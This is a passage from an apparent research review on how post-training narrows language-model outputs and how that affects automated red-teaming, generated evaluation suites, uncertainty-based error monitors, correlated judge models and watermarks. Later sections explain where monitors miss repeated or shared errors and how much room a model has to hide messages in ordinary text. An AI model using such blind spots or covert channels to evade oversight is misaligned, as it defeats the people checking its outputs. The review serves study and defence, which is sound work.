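|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 |
| Novelty bonus (Hong and colleagues) | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Specific goals, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 |
| Specific goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 |
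| Several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 |

No trained generator was as varied as the untrained one, but the multi-step versions recovered over half of its overall diversity while most of their tests still succeeded. However, Beutel and colleagues found that the novelty bonus produced tests that looked fairly uniform to a human reader. The success column also counts any answer that a general moderation classifier flagged. When answers were judged against each test's specific goal, the success rate was only 15 per cent for the one-attempt method and 3 per cent for the multi-step ones. The generators had mostly learned to trigger the classifier, so a long list of varied goals did not mean that the tests covered them.

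Quality-diversity search sets the categories in advance. Rainbow Teaming (2024) searches for effective tests across a grid of categories, so a success in one cell does not displace tests in the others. Beutel and colleagues note that this approach requires more manual work to define the kinds of variety, and a grid cannot reveal a category that its designers left out. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning by directly rewarding variety in style and type of risk, on the grounds that distance between embeddings guarantees neither. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty bonuses based on past tests encourage variety at first but work less well as training continues.

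Other recent work measures diversity by what the target does rather than by the wording of the tests. In *SIRAJ* (2025), which tests AI agents, showing the generator its earlier tests raised the average number of distinct sequences of tool calls from 18.3 to 28.4. This measure is closer to what a red team wants to know, since two very different prompts may trigger the same behaviour.

Variety can also help tests transfer to new situations. In one comparison in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of test but raised it on unfamiliar ones. With another combination of settings, the same term made training fail almost completely, and the researchers could not explain why.

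Variety is now an explicit goal in red-teaming. *GPT-Red* (2026) is meant, among other things, to produce different types of test for the same objective, and the generator in *CART* (2026) receives a written diversity requirement each round. But instructions alone may not be enough. In another of Beutel and colleagues' experiments, asking for a different test each time did not help unless training had also rewarded tests for being different.

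### Generated evaluation suites

Evaluation suites written by models have similar problems even when nobody trains the generator to find failures. In Bloom, for example, a suite of 50 tests with the diversity setting at 0.2 consists of ten distinct scenarios plus four variations on each. The variations, like paraphrases of one request, are not independent tests.

The choice of generator also determines which questions a test suite contains. Gupta and colleagues had four models write questions to test for political bias. GPT-5 wrote almost only neutral questions, Grok 4 wrote many more with a Democratic slant, and Kimi K2 wrote more with a conservative one. Changing the model or settings could shift the political slant of the questions, but none of the configurations they tried produced many questions about culture.

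Some suites publish diversity figures. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) sorts 500 tests for each behaviour into 20 topic clusters and reports entropies between 2.88 and 2.94, against a maximum of 3.00. This is equivalent to an even spread over about 18 or 19 topics, so the tests are distributed almost evenly. But the entropy covers only tests in the suite, so a subject missing from all 500 would not lower it.

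Yadav tested coverage by planting seven defects in an airline's customer-service agent. A generated suite of 90 scenarios detected one, and a hand-written suite of 50 detected none. The main reason for the misses was that scores were averaged over the whole suite. Only 12 generated scenarios involved the cancellation tool, and the agent without defects passed eight of them. Removing the tool, one of the planted defects, could therefore lower the overall score by at most 8/90, or 9 percentage points, just under the 10-point threshold for detection. On the 12 relevant scenarios alone, the pass rate fell by 67 points. Another defect, a deleted policy clause, was relevant to none of the 90 scenarios.

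Using more varied test requests helped a little. Among suites of 30 scenarios, those with only routine requests detected no faults, while those that mixed routine, unusual and difficult requests made six detections in 140 trials. The faults were ordinary software faults in one agent, so the detection rates may not carry over to harmful behaviour.

Developers can fill gaps with material from other sources. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 starting scenarios to Petri, an Anthropic tool that explores a model's behaviour in a more open-ended way than Bloom does. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) combines scenarios from Bloom and Petri with hand-written ones based on documented incidents. People review the generated scenarios for realism.

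### The Good–Turing estimate

A red team can estimate how much its generator has left to find. Suppose it has 1,000 findings, sorted by type, and 20 of them are of types seen exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is

types seen exactly once / number of findings = 20/1,000 = 2 per cent

To see why, suppose we set aside each of the 1,000 findings in turn and compare it with the other 999. A finding is of a new type only if its type occurs once in the whole set, which is true of 20 of them. The generator's next finding therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of being of a type the red team hasn't seen.

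If the 1,000 findings came from 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new type of failure is 20/10,000, or 0.2 per cent. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses this version of the estimate, which counts only the items of interest, to choose which of several sources to query next. A red team could choose between generators in the same way.

The estimate also depends on how finely the team sorts its findings. If it used five broad categories, it would probably see each one many times and get an estimate of zero. If it counted every different wording as a separate category, nearly every finding would be unique and the estimate would approach 100 per cent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) found this effect in motion-sensor data, where finer categories increased the share of probability in poorly covered ones.

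Chance also adds error. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the estimator's worst-case squared error is about 0.6/n for n findings. With 1,000 findings, the typical error in the worst case is about 2.5 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself, though in most cases the error would be smaller.

Teams that recalculate the estimate after each batch and stop at the first low figure will sometimes stop because of a lucky batch. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper bound that stays valid however often the team checks it. They tested it on real sessions with coding agents, in which they had identified 538 types of failure. It took an average of 3,045 sessions to confirm that the next one had less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing a new type.

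### Why a collapsed generator passes the check

The Good–Turing estimate describes the process that produced the findings. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes this point about software testing. If a machine generates the inputs, the estimate describes what that machine would find next. It describes what the next user will encounter only if the reports come from users.

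Suppose 30 per cent of the failures users meet belong to ten common types, and the other 70 per cent are spread evenly over 1,000 rare types. One generator produces only the ten common types, equally often. Another produces failures in the same proportions as users meet them. The table shows what a red team could expect after 1,000 findings from each.

| | Collapsed generator | Generator that matches users |
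|---|---|---|
| Types seen exactly once | 0 | about 348 |
| Good–Turing estimate | 0% | about 35% |
| Share of users' failures that are of unseen types | 70% | about 35% |

The collapsed generator gets a perfect score because it has produced each of its ten types about 100 times. But it has missed twice as much of what users will encounter as the other generator, whose estimate looks worse but is accurate.

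Li and colleagues can correct for some differences between tests and real use by weighting failures. If users send a kind of task ten times as often as testers do, each new failure on that task counts ten times. But the ratio must be known and limited, and weighting can't make up for tasks that the generator never writes.

A more direct check uses failures from real conversations, such as those developers collect after release. The red team sorts them into the same types and calculates what share its generator had already found. In the example, that share would be about 30 per cent for the collapsed generator and 65 per cent for the other. The calculation would still omit failures that the judge misses.

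## What does lower diversity do to monitors?

Lower diversity weakens monitors that rely on disagreement between a model's answers, because they can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Adding a second model is a limited check, since different models often make the same mistakes. Monitors that look for unusual outputs may work better, because a rare answer stands out more when the usual answers are alike, but the evidence for this is mainly calculation rather than measurement. Researchers have measured missed errors and shared mistakes, but mostly on factual questions and seldom on the same model before and after post-training.

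### How semantic entropy detects errors

A model that doesn't know an answer often guesses differently each time. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call these arbitrary errors confabulations. In their example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

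Semantic entropy can reveal such errors. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other. If seven answers name G12C and three name G12D, the semantic entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or 0.61 nats. A monitor can flag any answer to a question whose semantic entropy is above a chosen threshold.

If all ten answers wrongly name G12D, semantic entropy is zero, but it would also be zero if all ten were correct. The measure detects uncertainty, so it cannot distinguish a consistent error from knowledge.

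Measuring semantic entropy in long answers takes more steps. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people. They split the text into 150 factual claims and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers to those questions and calculated semantic entropy for each claim.

The usual score for an error detector is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while ordinary entropy, which also counts differences in wording, averaged 0.691.

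The models in those 30 combinations were all chat or instruction-tuned, so semantic entropy can work well after post-training. Its main limit, which Farquhar and colleagues also state, is that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

### The results in *The Alignment Tax*

Liu tested semantic entropy as an error detector on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions. On the 40 per cent of questions where all ten of the model's answers were grouped as having the same meaning, semantic entropy did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.500, while token entropy scored 0.603.

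The 0.500 follows from the definition, because every question in that set has a semantic entropy of zero, which makes every comparison between a right and a wrong answer a tie. The useful measurements are how often semantic entropy is zero and how well another signal performs on those questions.

| Questions | Semantic entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten answers in one group | 0.500 | 0.603 |
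| Answers in several groups | 0.572 | 0.587 |

Semantic entropy also did poorly when the answers differed, with an AUROC of 0.572, so it would have been of little use even if no question had collapsed into one group. Much of the weakness therefore probably comes from the choice of questions, since a model that has learned a misconception may state it confidently.

Token entropy was hardly better. It scored 0.603, which means it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one about three times in five. Across all 790 questions it scored 0.599, about the same as the 0.588 for a method that compares the embeddings of five sampled answers. It worked in only half of the 24 question categories. In the rest, wrong answers tended to have lower token entropy than right ones.

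The scores depend on how the answers are marked. A small Llama model marked 54.6 per cent of them correct, while a rule based on shared words accepted 25.9 per cent and left many undecided. Switching to the word rule lowered token entropy's AUROC from 0.599 to 0.571, a change almost as large as some of the differences between methods. In another comparison in the same paper, token entropy's AUROC is only 0.490 for the main model, Qwen3-14B.

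Liu, the only author, tested open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters at reduced numerical precision. For the comparison with base models, Liu counted groups of answers and did not report error detection. The comparison therefore shows that post-training removed variety that semantic entropy needs, but not that semantic entropy caught more errors before post-training.

Token entropy was more useful on school mathematics problems, where wrong answers came with more uncertainty. It scored 0.724, and refusing to answer the more uncertain half of the questions raised accuracy from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent. But response length scored 0.849, and adding token entropy to it brought almost no improvement.

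### Replications on other models

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found the same blind spot in larger and newer models. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B on seven benchmarks, sampling at least ten answers to each question. The share of wrongly answered questions whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39 per cent on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99 per cent on summaries of financial texts.

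The table gives the AUROC of three signals for GPT-5.4. Graded similarity measures how alike the answers are without sorting them into groups. The token signal combines the model's uncertainty about each token with how much its confidence varies between answers.

| Benchmark | Semantic entropy | Graded similarity | Token signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
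| AmbigQA | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| HotpotQA (several reasoning steps) | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Long answers on regulatory filings | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.685 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

The results for cheques and financial summaries suggest that the grouping rule caused some of the failure. The rule grouped answers by embedding similarity, which can be very high for two answers that differ only in an amount or a company name. It would then put them in one group even though they disagree about the fact that matters. Graded similarity keeps some of that difference, which may be why it did so much better on these two benchmarks. In such cases, the model's answers had not fully collapsed, and a better comparison could still find the disagreement.

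Token signals also missed many errors. When all the answers to a question fell into one group, 21 to 56 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, had less token uncertainty than the typical right answer. Each benchmark had only 30 to 200 questions, so Pawar and colleagues warn against reading much into close rankings.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effect of post-training more directly, by comparing Llama 3.1 70B with a version that had received further RLHF. The AUROC for using the model's confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance, although the model's average confidence moved slightly closer to its accuracy. The comparison covers a single pair of models, and the signal was already weak before the further RLHF.

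A related blind spot can develop within a single long answer. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, scored false claims written by four Qwen3 models. When one false claim directly followed another, its semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower than that of the first claim in the run. These follow-on claims were also more common, at 10,900 compared with 2,858 first claims. Once a model has written a false claim, that claim becomes part of the text the model continues, and the model can build on the mistake with little uncertainty. This happens whether or not post-training has narrowed the model's outputs, and it means a monitor is most likely to notice the start of a run of errors and miss the rest.

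### Detectors that don't need disagreement

Some detectors use the probabilities behind a repeated answer, because a model may give the same wrong answer ten times while assigning fairly low probability to its tokens. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) records token probabilities alongside semantic entropy for this reason. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the raw scores that a model computes before converting them to probabilities. Liu reports that this method raised the AUROC by about 13 per cent when all answers fell into one group, which would take it from 0.500 to roughly 0.565.

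Detectors that use a model's internal activity have done much better. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92 on TruthfulQA, while semantic entropy scored 0.58, close to Liu's result. These probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Liu cites two other detectors of this kind, HALT and HalluShift, with reported scores of 0.877 and 0.899.

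*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to predict semantic entropy from a single pass through the model, without sampling multiple answers. But if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, the semantic entropy is zero and the training label marks the answer as certain. A probe trained on these labels would probably miss the same errors that semantic entropy does.

Probes trained on correctness avoid that problem, but they need examples that someone has marked and may work less well on new kinds of question. Farquhar and colleagues found that such a classifier averaged 0.687, well below semantic entropy, and that its performance fell when the training questions differed from the test questions. The ranking was reversed on TruthfulQA, probably because the errors there tend to be confident misconceptions, which a trained probe detects better, rather than the arbitrary guesses that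 semantic entropy is good at detecting. Outside monitors usually can't use probes on commercial models because probes need access to the model's internal activity.

### Measuring whether two models make the same mistakes

If one model's answers all agree, a monitor could ask a different model. This works only if the second model makes different mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for multiple-choice questions called CAPA. Raw agreement is misleading because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. CAPA therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

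CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the same chance for two unrelated models that put the same average probability on the correct option as the original two and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options.

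Suppose two models each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with five options. Their expected agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² × 1/4 = 0.65. If they actually agree 79 per cent of the time, CAPA is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree.

Goel and colleagues then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51 per cent compared with 41 per cent). After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending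 on the judge.

They also compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Better models may therefore be worse at catching one another's remaining errors.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure, the rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60 per cent, while random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, it was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

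Models can easily share errors more often than random choice would predict, because question writers often include one wrong option that looks right. People would also choose that option more often than the other wrong ones, so the figures show that models share errors, but not that they share more than a group of human reviewers would.

One test shows the effect on monitoring by using a judge model's answers as the answer key for other models. If the judge and another model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of weaker models. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong. A weak monitor watching a strong model would probably miss errors they share and flag correct work as wrong.

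Language models acting as judges can also favour their own text, according to earlier studies that Goel and colleagues cite. A monitor with this bias would tend to be lenient towards a copy of itself.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same failure 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss is

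p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that each reviewer misses. With ρ at 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5 per cent.

| Correlation between misses | Failures that both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 82 |
| 1 | 100 |

One reviewer alone would miss 100 failures. A second reviewer would catch 90 of those if the two reviewers' misses were independent, but only 45 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

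A pair of better reviewers can also miss more failures than a pair of weaker ones if their misses are more correlated. Two reviewers who each miss 5 per cent of failures, with a correlation of 0.8 between their misses, will both miss about 4 per cent. Two who each miss 10 per cent, with a correlation of 0.2, will both miss 2.8 per cent.

Asking the same model twice is usually one of the least effective ways to improve monitoring. If post-training has made a monitor's verdicts on a given output nearly identical, taking a vote over many of them uses more compute without catching much more.

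Developers can measure the correlation, ρ, by giving both reviewers a set of known failures. If each reviewer either flags or passes an output and both have the same miss rate, CAPA without probabilities equals ρ. The studies of model similarity used knowledge questions, and in one case job applications, so their figures should not go into this formula as estimates for harmful outputs. Two monitors could have similar gaps in their knowledge of biology and still differ in how well they spot deception.

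### The One-Word Census

Different models also often give the same answer to questions that have no wrong answer. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one item in each of 96 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers for trees, and "hammer" 95 per cent of those for tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time.

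Because the answers are single words, the study could count exact matches, which avoids the problem with embedding similarity that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about the "Artificial Hivemind" results. Even when models did not name ketchup as a condiment, 91 per cent of their answers were mustard.

People's answers vary more than models' answers. In the 14 categories with full human data, the models' most common answer took 75 per cent of the votes when each model had one vote, while people's most common answer took 34 per cent. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is only approximate, because the human answers came from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could.

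The census makes it less plausible that models from different companies are independent reviewers, but it does not measure shared blind spots. Two models that both name an oak first could still disagree about whether a piece of code is safe.

### How much of the similarity comes from post-training?

Post-training seems to strengthen preferences that models already share. Parikh asked the same questions of models saved after each stage of training and measured, in bits, how surprising their answers were given the answers of the 105 models. Each additional bit means the answer is half as common among those models.

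| Stage | Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 7 billion | Tulu 3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.88 | 5.82 | 8.69 |
| SFT | 2.44 | 3.74 | 5.62 |
| DPO | 2.18 | 3.36 | 5.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.15 | 3.26 | 5.92 |

SFT produced the largest change in all three cases. This is partly because base models often fail to answer in one word, which makes their output look more unusual than their preferences are.

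A second test avoided that problem by comparing the probabilities each model gave to the most common answers, about six per category. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent expected by chance. SFT did not increase that percentage, but in the largest model it raised the favourite's share of the total probability for those answers from 44 to 58 per cent. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that base models already contain traces of the preferences that assistants show.

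Post-training can also move a model away from the others. Two DeepSeek models derived from the same base model scored 1.61 and 3.23 bits, and the newer one was among the most unusual in the census. Settings after training also matter, since 22 of the 25 models that let users turn reasoning off gave more conventional answers with it on.

Goel and colleagues found that the similarity of models' mistakes rose more steeply with capability among instruction-tuned models than among base models. The base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a similarity score (CAPA) of 0.04, and their instruction-tuned versions scored 0.17. For Falcon3 and Mistral 7B, the score rose from 0.02 for the base versions to 0.16 for the instruction-tuned ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data.

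However, CAPA can rise just because models become more confident. Suppose two models favour the same option on every two-option question, and that option is correct 70 per cent of the time. If each gives its favourite a probability of 0.6, their CAPA is 0.03. If post-training raises that probability to 0.95 without changing any favourite, their CAPA rises to 0.78, even though they favour the same wrong answers as before. Comparing only the models' top choices would show whether instruction tuning creates new shared errors or makes existing ones more visible.

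Before post-training, two models with the same weak preference for a wrong answer would often give different answers by chance, which would alert the monitor. After post-training, both would give the wrong answer almost every time, so the monitor would rarely have a difference to detect.

### Unusual answers against a narrow baseline

A monitor can also compare the answer a user received with fresh answers to the same prompt. Suppose it draws ten new answers and raises an alarm if none is the same kind as the original. In the wasp example, where petrol is the dangerous answer, this check works better after post-training.

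| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flagging a petrol answer | 35% | 99% |
| Share of all answers flagged | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| Share of flagged answers that are petrol | 52% | 4% |

Before post-training, the petrol answer has a probability of 10 per cent, so one of the ten new answers will often match it and cancel the alarm. After post-training, its probability is 0.1 per cent, so a match is very unlikely. Reviewers also have fewer alarms to check, although most are now for harmless answers such as spraying the nest. The ten new answers would usually all agree, so a monitor that only calculated their semantic entropy would let the petrol answer pass.

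The check fails if the model's usual answer is harmful, because the new answers would match it. It also requires ten extra answers per prompt. These figures come from invented probabilities, and a real test would require running the same monitor on a model before and after post-training.

Narrow habits also make it easier to notice that a model has changed. If a model asked to name a tree says "oak" 99 per cent of the time, it will give some other answer at least twice in eight attempts only about 0.3 per cent of the time, so that result would be strong evidence of a change. A model that says "oak" 60 per cent of the time would produce the same result in 89 per cent of tests.

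Some evidence suggests that the baseline is stable enough for this. Parikh repeated 31 prompts with 41 models between July and October 2026, and the models' combined answers changed only about as much as two random halves of the same data differ. The most common answer changed for only two prompts. But an individual model can change while the combined answers stay the same, and a harmful change might not affect which tree a model names when asked for one.

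### Less room for hidden messages

A model could hide a message in ordinary-looking text by using a secret code to choose among plausible words. A receiver who knows the code could read the message from those choices. If the text must be statistically identical to the model's normal output, the message can carry, on average, at most as many bits as the output's entropy, which is zero when the model has only one possible answer.

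Post-training often lowers that limit. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models had lower perplexity than base models in all 12 combinations of model and task tested. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step.

Token entropy in the Zephyr models fell by about a third during post-training. Over 100 tokens, this lowers the limit on the size of a hidden message from about 170 bits to about 112, which is still enough for a password of 17 random keyboard characters. The reduction therefore makes hidden messages shorter but does not prevent them.

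Some post-training may even create more room for a secret code, which can use differences in wording. In the Olmo 3 study, wording became more varied on most tasks while meaning became less varied. Liu also cites an analysis in which reinforcement learning with program-checked rewards increased token entropy but reduced the variety of final answers.

A monitor could disrupt codes in the wording by having another model rephrase each answer, which would leave the sender mainly the choice of meaning. In the wasp example, the choice among four kinds of answer could carry up to 1.85 bits before post-training and up to 0.23 bits after. This is the clearest way narrower meaning would help against hidden messages, but these figures are theoretical limits and assume that the sender wants to stay undetectable. A model that accepts some risk of discovery can send more by writing less typical text.

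### Weaker watermarks

A watermark is a hidden signal that developers add so that software can recognise their model's text. It relies on the model having several plausible words to choose from, so lower entropy weakens it.

One common watermark design uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens at each step, then makes the green ones somewhat more likely. About half the tokens in ordinary text are green, so a text with many more green tokens probably came from the model.

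Suppose the model is choosing between one green and one red token, and the watermark multiplies the green token's odds by e², or about 7.4. If the two tokens were equally likely before the watermark, the green one now appears 88 per cent of the time. If one token had a probability of 0.97, the watermark can rarely change the choice, and the green token appears only 59 per cent of the time, averaged over which token is green.

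For a detector to allow only about one false alarm in 30,000 texts, the number of green tokens must be four standard deviations above half. The first text would reach that level after about 28 tokens, and the second after about 480. Real text mixes certain and uncertain choices, so the difference between a base model and an assistant would be smaller. Short factual answers would be the hardest to mark because they involve few real choices.

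A model's habits could be a partial substitute, since they identify its text without any added signal. Parikh found that models from the same family share some rare answers. For 56 of 93 models, the closest match in the census was from the same family, compared with 43 expected from their general tendencies alone. But none of the 5,460 pairs of models tested stood out, even with answers to 96 chosen prompts. A monitor tracing a single piece of text would usually have much less evidence.

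## Can lost diversity be restored, and would that help oversight?

Changing the prompt, the sampling settings or the training can restore some of the diversity that post-training removes. These changes can help auditors find answers that ordinary sampling would miss, but the results do not show how often users would receive those answers without the changes. In one comparison of training methods, some of the models with more varied output also gave harmful answers more often.

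### Asking for several answers at once

Any chatbot user can try Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method from Zhang and colleagues, who also proposed typicality bias as a cause of narrowing. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of a single joke. The prompt can also ask for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 0.10.

One explanation is that a collapsed model gives its most typical response to any prompt. When the prompt asks for one joke, that response is a well-worn joke, but when it asks for a distribution of jokes, the typical response is a spread that may resemble the one in the model's pretraining text.

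On poems, stories and jokes, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request, measured by embedding distance. It also preserved more of the base model's diversity through post-training. On poems, the base model behind Tulu 3 70B had a diversity score of 45.4 per cent. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8 per cent after SFT and 10.8 per cent after DPO, while with Verbalized Sampling it stayed at around 30 per cent.

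Some of this gain comes from just asking for a list. The table shows how people rated the variety of the answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer at a time | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced nearly all of the gain in diversity, but for poems and stories the probabilities mattered more. Adding probabilities also made little difference on questions with many short answers, such as naming a US state. In 100 samples, direct requests covered 10 per cent of the valid answers, lists covered 64 per cent, and lists with probabilities covered 67 per cent. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. With up to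 100 answers per question, adding probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage from 92.8 to 87.2 per cent and raised a small Llama model's from 92.4 to 93.8 per cent.

Quality can also drop. A judge model's average score for GPT-4.1's stories fell from 59.7 to 54.5 with Verbalized Sampling, although the score for Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

Prompts of this kind do not restore all of the lost diversity. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen and Llama models for several different stories in one conversation. The stories became more varied, but not as varied as the base models'. A Berkeley thesis, *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, describes SimpleStrat, a more structured approach in which the model divides the possible answers into groups and the software then samples from each group.

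### Supplying a perspective

A prompt can also tell the model which point of view to take. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model rarely expresses other views unless asked, from a loss of steerability, in which it fails to express them even when asked.

Researchers used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each of the two answers reflected one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side and tested checkpoints throughout training. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. They could initially take either side when instructed, but became steadily worse at taking the opposing one. RLHF and DPO had similar effects, which were stronger when the KL penalty was weaker.

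Most failures occurred because the model no longer recognised which answer matched the requested view. In only a small share, the model recognised the matching answer but chose the other one. Fine-tuning the models on recognition questions alone restored much of their steerability, while their default answers mostly stayed the same.

An auditor who asks a model for a view and does not get it should not conclude that training has erased that view. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the opposing answer could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more training. The researchers deliberately trained the models towards one side, so the experiment does not show how much steerability commercial assistants have lost.

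### Raising the temperature and removing the chat template

Raising the temperature requires control over the sampling settings. In the wasp example, raising the post-trained model's temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the number of samples needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the petrol answer from about 3,000 to about 120. But real answers contain many tokens, and a high temperature can produce a bad one at any point. Springer and colleagues found that raising the temperature lowered the quality of stories from models trained with ordinary SFT and, beyond a certain point, added no more variety.

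Changing the chat template requires control over the exact text that enters the model. The template is the fixed text that software puts around each message, including markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared the full template with a bare instruction on five post-trained models and nine tasks. The bare instruction gave more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones or with plain "user" and "assistant" labels recovered less variety than removing them.

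The table compares both formats with a third option, which keeps the template and asks the model to be creative. The results are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two rows give embedding distance, and the last two give the entropy of the recommended items.

| Task | Full template | Template with request for creativity | Bare instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 0.157 | 0.255 | 0.300 |
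| Short stories | 0.199 | 0.226 | 0.377 |
| Travel recommendations | 2.10 | 3.51 | 3.13 |
| Book recommendations | 2.15 | 0.95 | 3.23 |

Asking for creativity worked well for travel but made book recommendations much less varied. Raising the temperature added much less variety with the template than without it.

Removing the template can make the model less accurate on some tasks. When Yun and colleagues removed it from a Llama model they had fine-tuned, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39.4 to 23.9 per cent, although the score on a programming test rose from 16.5 to 30.5 per cent. A version trained and tested without a template scored 43.6 per cent on the mathematics, so the drop probably came from testing the model in a format it had not been trained on. For the same reason, an auditor who removes the template may see behaviour that would rarely occur in the chat product.

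### Changing supervised fine-tuning

Standard SFT keeps raising the probability of each example token even when it is already high. Klypa and Cherednichenko designed a loss called Tempered Focal (TOFU) that reduces this effect.

First, it calculates the error from a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, as if the temperature were 0.8. Suppose the model gives the example's next token a probability of 0.9 and one other token 0.1. The sharpened copy gives the example's token about 0.94, so the remaining error is 0.06 instead of 0.10 and training changes the model less. Second, it multiplies each change by

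g(p) = (1 − p)³ − 3p(1 − p)² ln p

where p is the original probability of the example's token. This factor is about 1.29 when p is 0.1 but only 0.004 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on tokens that the model considers unlikely. The first step is meant to reduce forgetting of the pretraining data, and the second to stop the model from neglecting rare patterns in the new data.

The researchers fine-tuned six models on about 52,000 instructions with example answers. On NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers are meaningfully different, Mistral-12B scored 6.6 with the standard loss and 8.2 with TOFU. It scored 8.0 with GEM, an earlier method that has the same effect as the sharpening step alone. The quality of the model's short stories fell only slightly, from 4.8 to 4.6 out of 5.

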